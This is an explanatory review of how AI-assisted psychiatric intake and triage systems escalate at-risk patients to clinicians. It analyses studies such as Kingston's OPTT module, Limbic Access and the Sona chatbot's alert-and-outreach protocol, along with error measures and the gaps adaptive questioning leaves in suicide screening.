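# Reliable escalation to clinicians in AI-assisted intake and triage

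## Intake, triage and where software enters

Psychiatric intake is the first structured gathering of a patient's complaint, history, symptoms and risks, before anyone decides on treatment. Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care and what kind they need. Traditionally a nurse, psychologist or psychiatrist does both by talking to the patient. Health services have begun to give parts of this work to online forms, chatbots that collect questionnaire answers and, so far mostly in research, large language models. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can hold a conversation and choose each question based on the last answer. Any such system will sometimes be used by a patient it cannot safely assess, such as someone close to suicide or someone whose answers contradict each other. The case then needs escalation, which means passing it, with the information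 gathered so far, to a named human expert who can assess it and act. The safety of intake software depends in large part on how reliably it escalates these cases.

### What clinicians decide

At an intake, the clinician identifies the main complaint, assesses the risk of self-harm, establishes the patient's psychiatric and medical symptoms and their severity, and decides the next step. The conversation usually also covers family history, work, housing, relationships, past treatment, and alcohol and drug use. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that intakes at Johns Hopkins University routinely take more than an hour. It also reports that clinicians' styles vary considerably and that the right next question depends on what the patient has just said, so two good intakes of the same person can look very different.

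Triage is a narrower job. In NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, it happens when a referral arrives. *Committee discussion*, on intake software, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, describes the steps. Staff check whether the person is at risk, whether their age and the location of their general practitioner (family doctor) make them eligible, and whether the service is likely to suit them. If there is concern about risk, a healthcare professional contacts the person to make sure they are safe, learn more and direct them to the right service. For everyone else, staff mostly decide how long the person will wait and how intensive their care will be, such as whether they see a psychiatrist next month or start with guided therapy online.

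Psychiatrists have no test for depression or bipolar disorder comparable to the blood test that can detect heart damage in a patient with chest pain. They use laboratory work mainly to rule out other causes, such as thyroid disease or intoxication, and base the diagnosis on what the patient reports and how the patient looks and speaks. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* points out that this reliance on language makes language models a natural tool for the field. However, the clinicians in the study watched recordings of simulated interviews while the models had only the transcripts, and the models marked more items "not assessable", especially those that require observation. When a patient types into a chat window at home, neither a model nor a clinician can see or hear the patient.

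What patients say also depends on what they are asked. Many do not mention thoughts of self-harm until a clinician asks directly and carefully, and some play down their drinking when it first comes up. Shi and colleagues considered both behaviors common enough to include in their simulated patients. These are language models instructed to answer as a patient whose facts are fixed in advance.

### The standard questionnaires

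Three short instruments are common in this field. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. Item 9 concerns thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, and services use it as a first signal of suicide risk. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) has four yes-or-no questions about wishing to be dead, feeling that one's family would be better off if one were dead, thoughts of killing oneself, and past attempts. A yes to any of them leads to a fifth question about current suicidal thoughts. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) grades suicidal thoughts from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent, and covers suicidal behaviour separately.

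Clinicians widely regard the C-SSRS as a global standard. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care, notes that such tools rely on structured, retrospective self-report and can miss what patients express at other times. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for pre-consultation mental health triage in disorders of gut-brain interaction*, illustrate another limitation with a patient who has bowel disease symptoms and a PHQ-9 total of 14. The score indicates severity but not whether the low mood comes from unpredictable symptoms, withdrawal out of embarrassment, or pre-existing depression. For this reason, they argue for collecting free text alongside the scores.

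### One patient's path

*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a system of roughly that kind, which ran at an outpatient psychiatric clinic in Kingston, Ontario, from October 2023 to March 2024. In October 2023, the clinic had 1,200 people on its waiting list. Ordinarily, a registered nurse triaged patients there by interviewing them for 45 minutes and then discussing the case with the team.

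Under the new arrangement, a coordinator phones a patient from the list. If the patient agrees, she opens an account on a commercial platform, OPTT, reads some introductory material and tells her story in her own words, by typing or speaking. She then fills in the PHQ-9, an anxiety questionnaire (the GAD-7) and the ASQ. If she is rated high-risk, the platform directs her to the emergency department and shows her crisis resources, and a psychiatrist and a nurse receive a notification and contact her.

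For the other patients, the software mainly makes a recommendation. A text classifier, trained on more than 5,000 accounts from public forums such as Reddit, identifies phrases that describe symptoms. The software also estimates how likely the patient is to complete a course of online therapy. A PHQ-9 score below 19 together with a good chance of completion points to low-intensity care, while severe symptoms or a poor chance of completion point to high-intensity care. The clinical team receives a report with the patient's answers, scores, suggested level of care and suggested therapy programme. Patients rated "mild" get a psychiatrist's appointment within six months, those rated "moderate" within three, and those rated "severe" or "inconclusive" within one. Inconclusive cases are seen this soon because someone still has to gather the information missing from the form. While waiting, the patient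 starts a therapist-supported online programme of about 10 to 12 weeks, after which the therapist and psychiatrist decide whether the appointment is still needed.

To test the recommendations, a psychiatrist read the same material and chose a level of care and a therapy programme for each patient before seeing the software's suggestions. Of 294 people contacted, 101 completed the module. Software and psychiatrist agreed on the level of care for 72 of the 101 (71%), and on the therapy programme for 72 as well. A program that called everyone "moderate" would have matched the psychiatrist's level of care for 51. The software chose the wrong programme for all four patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Preliminary analysis by Stephenson and colleagues found accuracy above 90% in the 65% of cases where the top suggestion had a probability over 40%, which implies that accuracy in the remaining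 cases was below 40%.

Waiting times in the clinic's general stream fell from about seven months to two, or 71%. The study's abstract presents this as the overall figure, but across all streams the wait fell from 14 months to about eight and a half, or 39%. There was no control group, and besides the algorithm, the project included six months of funding and an online therapy programme for everyone who took part. Staff also closed the files of 83 people who did not respond or had left Ontario, which would have shortened the waiting list without the algorithm. Some of the authors are affiliated with the company that sells the platform.

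Of the patients on the two lower levels, 63% never needed the psychiatrist. According to the abstract, the software placed them there. But the group sizes behind the percentage, 29 and 50, are closer to the psychiatrist's own sorting (29 mild, 51 moderate) than to the software's (27 and 55), so the percentage probably reflects the psychiatrist's judgement more than the software's. On acute danger, the software flagged all three patients whom the clinical team considered high-risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but three out of three is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of only about 30%.

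### Counting the errors

The Kingston numbers can also be used to define the usual measures of accuracy. Here, "severe" is the category that matters, because it brings an early appointment, and the psychiatrist's rating is the reference standard for whether the software is right or wrong.

| | Psychiatrist: severe | Psychiatrist: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software: severe** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
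| **Software: not severe** | 15 | 82 | 97 |
| **Total** | 18 | 83 | 101 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test correctly identifies, here 3 of 18, or 17%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test correctly classifies as not having it, 82 of 83, or 99%. Positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive result who have the condition, 3 of 4, or 75%. Under-triage means assigning a patient a lower urgency than they need, and over-triage means assigning a higher one. An over-triage rate depends on its denominator. The single case here is 1% of the 83 patients who were not severe and 25% of the 4 the software classified as severe.

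A system can therefore agree with a psychiatrist in 71% of cases and still identify only one in six severe patients. The table is slightly unfair to the software, because an "inconclusive" rating also leads to an early appointment. The software rated 12 of the 18 severe patients moderate, so at most three could have been rated inconclusive. Counting those three would raise sensitivity to 33%, but inconclusive ratings would also have brought forward at least nine patients whom the psychiatrist rated mild or moderate. A psychiatrist read every file in the study, but a clinic that acted on the software alone would have given 12 severely ill patients a three-month target instead of a one-month target.

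Positive predictive value falls as a condition gets rarer, even if the test stays the same, which matters for suicide screening in particular. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients of whom 180 need urgent help, it flags 162 of them and 82 patients who don't, so about two alarms in three are genuine. If only 10 of the 1,000 need urgent help, it flags 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so a clinician who responds to every alarm will find a real emergency about one time in twelve.

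### Forms, rules and language models

With a fixed form, every patient answers the same questions. The designers of a rule-based symptom checker specify in advance which question follows each answer and which advice follows each combination of answers. One can trace why the checker sent a patient where it did, but it cannot follow up a remark that its designers did not foresee. A language-model interviewer composes each question from the conversation so far. AMIE, a research system from Google, keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan, and uses these to generate its questions. The Kingston module falls between these types. It analyses free text with a language-processing model, but its published description does not mention asking patients follow-up questions about their account.

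Limbic Access is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services. Patients refer themselves by answering its questions in free text and with buttons. Machine learning then infers the most likely problems and, where these remain uncertain, selects extra questionnaires, for example on panic or social anxiety, according to the company's own researchers (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*). The chatbot directs patients who indicate acute risk, such as suicidal intent, to emergency services and sends the Talking Therapies service a "crisis alert". The clinician who later assesses the patient gets a structured report.

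About 40% of Talking Therapies services routinely use Limbic's tool, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*; Limbic claims 45% and more than 500,000 patients. Several services use a simpler competitor, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant. In July 2025, NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* allowed both tools for people aged 16 and over, provided they have regulatory approval and the missing evidence is being collected. It called them low-risk partly because they gather information for a healthcare professional and make no clinical judgement independently of one. However, experts advising the committee worried that the algorithms might present information selectively and so steer the assessment.

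The evidence so far is mostly about efficiency. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who came through Limbic Access with 43,294 who came by other routes. Clinicians' assessments were 12.7 minutes shorter in the chatbot group, and 58% of those who finished treatment recovered, compared with 27% in the other group. A referral form is unlikely to have doubled the recovery rate. Patients were not randomly assigned to a route, and the data suggest selection, since chatbot users who skipped the clinical questions still had a 47% recovery rate, although only about 150 of them finished treatment. The study comes from the company behind the tool, and it does not measure how often the tool misses someone in danger. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before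 assessment* (Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues), the independent review behind NICE's decision, found no relevant information on quality and accuracy.

Language-model interviewers have also been used with real patients, so far under close supervision and outside psychiatry. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE interviewed 100 people before urgent-care visits at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. A physician followed every chat live, ready to step in if a patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, became distressed, faced clinical harm or asked to stop, but none had to. However, clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental-health complaints because the system had not been validated for them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered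 AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 802 participants in the United States and an agent whose task was not triage but gathering clinical context and helping patients prepare questions for their doctor.

Psychiatry seems to be slightly behind in this kind of interviewing. Shi and colleagues mention start-ups exploring chatbots for psychiatric intake, but consider it too risky to test an unvalidated system directly on psychiatric patients. Their September 2026 study compared an interviewer built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with six clinicians, using only simulated patients.

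## What counts as a reliable escalation

In hospitals, escalating care means bringing in help when a patient on a ward gets worse. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care* calls an escalation successful when staff detect the deterioration, communicate it and act on it. Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024) recorded 151 escalations during 105 hours of observation in two NHS hospital trusts for *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*. They divided the process into 27 small tasks, with 15 in detection, eight in communication and four in action.

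Intake software needs the same three stages. The definition of escalation requires the information gathered so far to go with the case, because without the patient's answers the clinician has to start again. It requires a named expert, because if the message goes to a whole department, everyone may assume a colleague has dealt with it. The expert also needs both the training to judge the risk and the authority to act on it.

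### What escalation is not

Software often responds to a worrying remark by asking another question. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a design in which the software responds to hopeless or figurative language with a clarifying question before any decision to escalate. This is often sensible, since a patient who says "I can't go on like this" may be talking about a job. But if the patient closes the window instead of answering, no clinician learns of the remark.

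A system abstains when it declines to give a judgement, whether or not anyone else then gives one. At the Kingston clinic, an "inconclusive" rating was an abstention, but it also led to an early appointment. Without an arrangement like that, an abstention only leaves a field empty in a record.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the US company Grow Therapy offers its therapists' clients for use between sessions. The coach had held more than 350,000 conversations by the time of the paper. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company. The coach refuses to diagnose or recommend medication and tells clients to take such questions to their therapist, but the client still has to contact the therapist.

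Showing a crisis-line number also leaves the next step to the patient, and nobody finds out whether the patient called. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Even when a chatbot does show a number, it alerts nobody else, which matters most for people who confide only in the software. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after telling ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts.

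OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes something closer to escalation. A user can name one adult as a contact in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, and ChatGPT can then alert the contact. The contact is usually a friend or relative rather than a clinician. ChatGPT notifies no one if the user has not set up the feature, which NPR (2026) found hard to locate.

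Routine review of every case differs from escalation because nobody selects the cases. The psychiatrist in the Kingston study read every file, and so would still see a patient the software had failed to flag. Scult and colleagues argue that routine review becomes unreliable at scale. They cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes, and conclude that a clinician who reads hundreds of conversations may overlook the few that matter. In their own system, a second language model monitors each conversation. If a client expresses active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the chat and displays the number of the national crisis line (988). It also notifies the treating therapist, which is the only one of these steps that counts as escalation.

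### Alerts that lead nowhere

An alert that nobody reads is not an escalation, because the case has not reached an expert. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared two forms of alert in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt from the medical record. In 596 encounters with higher-risk patients, the clinician got either a pop-up window or a small notice in the patient's summary panel, which opened the same window if the clinician hovered over it. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of encounters with the pop-up but only 4% of those with the notice. Even with the pop-up, the records contained a risk assessment for only 63 of the 121 encounters in which the clinician had decided to do one.

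An escalation is harder to classify when the clinician receives the case but cannot reach the patient by phone. It can still protect the patient if the clinician can act without an answer, for example by calling an emergency contact or asking a crisis service to visit. If the protocol ends after a few calls and an email, the case counts as a miss even though the software worked.

A wrong summary can mislead even a clinician who reads the alert at once and reaches the patient. Ede and colleagues cite evidence that conversations about a deteriorating patient can leave the two sides with different views of the risk, and that a standard handover format does not eliminate the problem. Language models can also introduce errors. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that an ex "was abusing me" and that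 they never reported it. The clinicians who labelled the conversation considered the abuse ongoing, but all six models in the example classified it as past. A therapist who receives the summary "past domestic violence" has little reason to call the same day. An alert should therefore include the patient's own words next to the software's interpretation.

### A chain of conditional probabilities

These failures occur at different points, and a patient is safe only if none of them happens. For patients who need an expert, the reliability of an escalation can be written as a product:

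P(success) = P(elicited) × P(recognised | elicited) × P(sent | recognised) × P(reached | sent) × P(expert decides well | reached)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that the software recognises the relevant fact, given that the interview has brought it out. Each factor applies only to patients for whom all the earlier steps succeeded. "Sent" here means that the alert arrives and a clinician sees it.

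Suppose 50 patients at an intake service have suicidal thoughts. The first three rates below are assumptions, and the last is close to the contact rate in the Sona study described in the next part.

| Step | Rate | Patients remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient discloses the thoughts | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Software flags the disclosure | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Alert arrives | 100% | 36 | 0 |
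| Clinician reaches the patient | 42% | 15 | 21 |

If clinicians assess everyone they reach, about 15 of the 50 get an assessment. If clinicians then decide well in 90% of those cases, about 13 or 14 of the 50 get a good decision.

A perfect classifier would raise the number of assessments from 15 to only about 17, whereas raising the contact rate to 70% would bring it to 25. A developer who works only on detection, the step that is easiest to test on a computer, may improve the system very little. The alert log also doesn't show the losses at the first step, where patients never disclose the thoughts.

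Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate describes the right group. A contact rate for everyone who triggers an alert may be too high for those in real danger, because someone who is planning suicide may be less willing to answer a stranger's call. A second alert gives the clinician another chance to reach the patient. If the attempts were independent, a 42% contact rate per alert would mean reaching 66% of patients after two alerts, but someone who avoids the first call will probably avoid the second.

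### The Sona study

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports figures for several of these steps from Sona, a working chatbot for psychological well-being that talks to users by voice or text. The study ran in two phases with separate groups of US adults.

In the first phase, in April 2026, 624 people completed the PHQ-9 in the app as a fixed form, which the language model neither worded nor scored. Any answer above zero on item 9 triggered an alert, and 81 people (13%) gave such an answer. They saw a message with crisis resources and a notice that someone from the team would contact them. At the same time, a notification appeared in the clinical team's Slack channel. The first clinician to take the case marked it with an "eyes" emoji, so colleagues knew who was responsible, and phoned the participant to go through the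 ASQ.

Clinicians made the first call after 11.2 minutes on average, but reached only 25 of the 81 people (31%). Of those they reached, 22 agreed to the ASQ and seven screened positive, none with current suicidal thoughts. The clinicians emailed resources to the other 56, and two acknowledged receipt.

The second phase, in July 2026, had 650 participants, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The team added text messages and extended its hours from weekday daytime to 24 hours a day, five days a week. It also added a second trigger, in which a language model (Claude Opus 4.7) read the transcript after each conversation and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others.

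At baseline, 133 participants (20.5%) scored above zero on item 9. Over the following 30 days, the number of people with at least one alert rose to 172 (26.5%). They generated 284 alerts, 234 from item 9 and 50 from conversations. Clinicians reached 73 of the 172 (42.4%). The mean time to the first outreach attempt, whether or not the participant answered, was 11.5 minutes, but Glasner and colleagues could calculate it for only 91 of the 284 alerts. Alerts from conversations were delayed further because the classifier ran only after the conversation ended.

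Clinicians completed 71 ASQ assessments with 53 participants, so they assessed 31% of the people who had triggered an alert. At that rate, the 15 assessments in the illustration above would become 11. Of the 71 assessments, 30 were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was acute positive, meaning the participant was having thoughts of suicide at that moment. Clinicians also completed 16 safety plans, which are written steps for getting through a crisis, with 15 participants.

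The 30 negative results are not necessarily false alarms. Item 9 and the ASQ cover overlapping topics, so a person who reports such thoughts in the app and then answers no to every ASQ question may have felt better by then, may have meant self-harm without a wish to die, or may have disclosed something on a form that they would not tell a caller.

The participant with the acute-positive result had already triggered an alert at baseline. Clinicians phoned, emailed and texted but got no reply. At the 30-day follow-up, the participant triggered another alert and again did not answer the phone, but replied to texts and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The participant declined further assessment and a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach the emergency contact. The clinician then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone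 is safe. Police met the participant, who denied suicidal intent and was not taken to an emergency department.

Glasner and colleagues call this an appropriate escalation. That seems fair for day 30, but a month had passed since the first alert, and nobody knows how much danger the participant was in during that month. The published protocol has a gap here because it describes welfare checks among the procedures for people whom the ASQ has classified as acute positive, and clinicians cannot use the ASQ with someone who does not respond.

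### Detection and contact

Glasner and colleagues separately tested the transcript classifier on CRADLE-Dialogue, a benchmark by Byun and colleagues of 600 conversations that GPT-5 wrote from Reddit posts and four mental health professionals labelled. The classifier raised an alert for all 58 conversations with ongoing active suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of 100% with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 93.8%. It raised no alert for 307 of the 309 conversations that contained neither an ongoing crisis nor an early warning sign, a specificity of 99.4%.

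However, these two groups are at the ends of the scale, where cases are easiest to judge. They make up 367 of the 600 conversations. The other 233 include passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead without a plan, and ambiguous early hints. Byun and colleagues found that models struggle with these hints. When models had to identify the exact turn at which a risk emerged, the best commercial one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 57 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct). The score was 70 when the task was only to say which risks the whole conversation contained. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

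The study also cannot show how many disclosures the classifier missed among Sona's own users. Clinicians looked for missed cases only in the conversations of people who had answered item 9 above zero or triggered a conversational alert. They found none, but they did not review the conversations of anyone whom both triggers had missed. Scult and colleagues describe a better arrangement, in which clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

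Even if the classifier is as good as the benchmark suggests, clinicians failed to reach 99 of the 172 people with alerts. Contact rates were higher in two US trials described in *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026), in which automated alerts led to calls from licensed clinicians. The clinicians made contact in 69% of 55 outreaches to sailors and 71% of 125 outreaches to veterans, compared with 98 of 284 alerts (35%) for Sona. The comparison is approximate because the two trials used a higher threshold on item 9, and clinicians in the veterans' trial first reviewed each alert and decided against calling in 75 of 200 cases.

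*Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol* reports on another trial, in which 40 of 41 new item 9 alerts had completed assessments. *Assessing suicidality during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes a project in Malawi in which staff screened patients by telephone, so patients were already talking to a person when they answered the question. Everyone who screened positive got a risk assessment.

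Many of the people Sona's clinicians could not reach kept talking to the chatbot. In the first phase, 48 of the 56 unreached participants had at least one further conversation with Sona, for a total of 444. In the second phase, 55 of 99 did, for a total of 546. The system therefore still had a way to reach them, although continued use does not mean that they were safe. A clinician who could join the chat, or a chatbot that asked the user to pick a time for a call, might have reached some of them. Glasner and colleagues suggest testing prompts from the chatbot but did not try them in this study.

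Reliability also depends on opening hours. A service can schedule a questionnaire for times when clinicians are on duty, but users choose when to have a conversation. Only 3 of 234 item 9 alerts in the second phase fell on a weekend, outside the team's hours, compared with 8 of the 50 conversational alerts.

### What "a human in the loop" establishes

People use "human-in-the-loop" for different arrangements. Scult and colleagues reserve the term for systems in which a clinician reviews every output, and call their own alert-based design "human-on-the-loop". Glasner and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for a design in which clinicians respond to alerts. A buyer who hears that a product has a human in the loop therefore cannot tell whether a clinician sees every case or only those the software selects.

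The claim has some support in Sona's case. Glasner and colleagues report no failed deliveries among 365 alerts across both phases, and clinicians documented the outreach and outcome for every alert. They argue that even incomplete contact may be a meaningful improvement over general-purpose chatbots, which typically provide no human response. Their argument seems right, though limited.

But the study cannot show that the calls made anyone safer, because it had no comparison group and did not test effects on self-harm. At 30 days, 38 of the 83 baseline-positive participants who completed the follow-up still reported thoughts of death or self-harm, and we can't tell what that figure would have been without the calls. Participants came from online recruitment platforms, and most were employed, so patients on a psychiatric waiting list might respond differently. The authors work for the chatbot's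 developer, Digital Therapeutics, Inc.

Outreach may not help patients at risk of suicide. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial offered two low-intensity programmes to outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that care management did not reduce self-harm compared with usual care, and that patients offered training in dialectical behaviour therapy skills had a significantly higher risk. These programmes differed from a crisis call within minutes, but they too seemed likely to help.

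The acceptability interviews are encouraging but limited. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants who had triggered alerts and heard from a clinician. Several found it reassuring that a real person was behind the software, and one said the call made them feel people were concerned about them. The call surprised several participants, including some who remembered the app's warning that it might happen. One was uncomfortable giving emergency contact numbers to an unexpected caller, and another suggested a separate notice at sign-up, which is relevant to consent to being contacted. The interviews did not include people who never responded, whose views would be most useful.

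A human responder can also change what patients disclose. Sona told participants before the screening that worrying answers could lead to a call, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some may have played down their thoughts to avoid a call. A stronger human response could therefore make the screening less likely to detect risk, and the alert log would show only fewer alerts.

For these reasons, a developer who claims to have a human in the loop should report how many patients remain after each step, what hours the clinicians cover and what happens when a patient does not answer. These figures would still leave out the reliability that matters, which is the share of patients in real danger whom an expert reaches in time. That share is hard to measure because clinicians usually establish who is in danger by talking to them. The 99 people whom Sona's clinicians never reached were not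 assessed, so the study cannot show whether they were at lower or higher risk than the 73 who responded. To find out, researchers would need information that does not depend on contact, such as later hospital and death records for everyone who triggered an alert and for a sample of those who did not.

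## What adaptive questioning finds and what it misses

Neither a clinician nor a classifier can detect a danger that the interview has not revealed. Patients can answer only so many questions before they tire or the appointment ends, so each question takes the place of another. One way to use those questions well is adaptive questioning, which means choosing each question based on what the patient has already said. Researchers often measure the result as field recovery, the share of clinically relevant facts about a patient that an interview brings out correctly.

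### Adaptive tests

Adaptive questioning is older than computers. In Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test, the examiner moved to easier or harder questions depending on how the child had done so far. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) lists what an adaptive test needs: a bank of questions with known statistical properties, a starting point, a way to score after each answer, a rule for selecting the next question and a rule for stopping.

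In psychiatry, the test estimates where a patient lies on a scale of severity, written θ. In the simplest model, each yes-or-no question has its own severity level b, and the probability that the patient says yes is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A patient whose severity equals b therefore has a 50% chance of saying yes. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* (Linacre, 2006) gives the information in one answer as P × (1 − P), and the standard error of the severity estimate as 1 divided by the square root of the total information so far.

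Information is highest at P = 0.5, where the answer is hardest to predict. Each question at that level contributes 0.25. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 requires total information of 4, or 16 such questions. If the patient has a 90% chance of saying yes to each question, each contributes only 0.09 and it takes 45 questions. So after every answer, the software re-estimates θ and picks the question with the most information at the new estimate. It stops once the standard error is small enough, so patients answer different numbers of questions but get about equally precise scores.

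Gibbons, Weiss and colleagues (2012), in *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Depression*, built an adaptive test from a bank of 389 questions. Most have five answer options, so each answer carries more information than a yes or no. In simulations using answers from people who had completed the whole bank, the test needed 12 questions on average to reach a standard error of 0.3, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with scores from all 389. The short version took a median of 2.3 minutes, compared with 52 for the full bank. With a standard error of 0.4, six questions were enough and the correlation was still 0.92.

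The test separated people with major depression from healthy volunteers well, with 92% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Psychiatric clinics also see many patients who have been in treatment for depression within the past two years but do not currently meet the criteria. When such patients were the comparison group, specificity dropped to 64%.

The CAT-MH, a battery of adaptive mental health tests, draws on the same 389 questions. *A randomized controlled trial on using predictive algorithm* is the protocol for a trial that uses CAT-MH severity scores to help assign community college students to levels of care. Another test in the battery selects questions to make a diagnosis rather than measure severity, and it uses four on average. *Prospective Assessment of Depression and Anxiety Trajectories Among Emergency Department Patients* cites a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 87% for this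 test, compared with 70% and 91% for the PHQ-9.

Gibbons and colleagues also print the full sequences of questions for two patients, which show what the method can miss. Both patients started with "I felt depressed". One answered "most of the time", and the next question was whether life had seemed not worth living. The other answered "a little of the time" and then got ten questions on subjects such as low spirits, worthlessness, sleep, fatigue and isolation, but none on suicide. That patient's test stopped at a standard error of 0.298 and put the probability of major depression at 33%.

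Adaptive software can skip a question about a suicide plan because it chooses questions by how much information it expects from the answers. Information here measures only how much an answer narrows the estimate of severity. Suppose that, at the current estimate, a patient has a 2% chance of saying yes to the question. The information in the answer is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a question the patient is equally likely to answer yes or no. The software will almost always choose another question, even though a yes would change the patient's care more than any other answer. It can therefore miss a patient who has few symptoms of depression but is still in danger.

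Gibbons and colleagues solved this by adding a mandatory suicide question at the end if the test has not already asked one. A yes alerts the person administering the test. The CAT-MH also has a separate adaptive suicide scale that draws on 111 questions. In *Validation of a Computerized Adaptive Test Suicide Scale (CAT-SS)*, US veterans needed a median of 11 questions and 107 seconds to complete it. Each 10-point increase in score was associated with a 50–77% increase in the likelihood of suicide-related outcomes at later follow-ups.

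Newer tests have the same gap. *FRIDA* (2025), a screening tool for hospital patients, estimates demoralisation, anxiety, irritability and depression together. In its worked example, a 46-year-old man got six questions, none directly about suicide.

How well a stopping rule works also depends on the question bank. In *Stopping Rules for Computer Adaptive Testing When Item Banks Have Nonuniform Information*, Morris, Bass and colleagues (2020) point out that a standard-error rule works when the bank has informative questions at every level of severity, but the questions in a health questionnaire may all target one end of the severity range. In the simulations by Gibbons and colleagues, 15% of the tests ended because the bank had no sufficiently informative question left, nearly always for people with very few symptoms.

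### What a language model gives up

Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot assess how well a patient functions or how urgently they need treatment. A language model's ability to follow up unexpected remarks therefore matters at intake.

A language model that chooses its own questions lacks the statistical calibration behind an adaptive test. Gibbons and colleagues used the answers of 798 people to estimate how much each question reveals at each level of severity. Without such estimates, scores from patients who answered different questions are not on a common scale, and there is no standard error to show how uncertain a result is or when to stop asking. The model can state how confident it is, but someone has to test separately whether its stated confidence is accurate.

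One compromise is to let the model choose questions but not write them. Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery* on the advice of clinicians, who worried that a model writing its own questions might ask something unsafe, inappropriate or misleading.

### The question-selection benchmark

Gui and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University collected 812 items from the intake materials of a large psychiatry department and kept 655 questions. They created simulated patients with ten yes-or-no facts each and gave the interviewer 20 turns to recover those facts.

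The study compared three ways of choosing questions. Random questioning drew from the whole bank. The fixed form followed an order based on psychiatric guidelines, with suicide risk near the start and a limit on the turns per topic. For adaptive questioning, the software drew 40 unused questions at random at each turn, and GPT-4o picked one based on the conversation so far and a list of the facts still missing. At the end, GPT-4o also read each transcript and marked every fact as true, false or unknown. The software discarded any marking that GPT-4o had given a confidence below 0.8.

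Four patients each appeared in five versions, from forthcoming and talkative to guarded and terse. Running every combination five times produced 300 sessions.

| | Random | Fixed form | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recovered correctly | 51.7% | 84.8% | 95.4% |
| Facts with any answer, right or wrong | 52.4% | 85.5% | 96.0% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
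| Facts recovered correctly, guarded and terse patients only | 26.5% | 59.5% | 89.0% |

Most of the gain over random questioning came from putting the questions in a sensible clinical order, which is also possible on a paper form. Adapting the questions to the patient's answers added another 10.6 percentage points on average. The adaptive interviewer led the form by almost 30 points with guarded, terse patients, but by an average of about six across the other four patient versions.

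Gui and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after an evasive answer. The form has only one question per topic, so it cannot follow up if the patient deflects, while the adaptive interviewer can ask a second question on the same topic. This explanation is convincing, but it makes the result less impressive, because the guarded patients were designed to hold back at first and disclose more when asked again. A fixed form with the rule "ask again if the answer is unclear" might close much of the gap, but the study did not include one.

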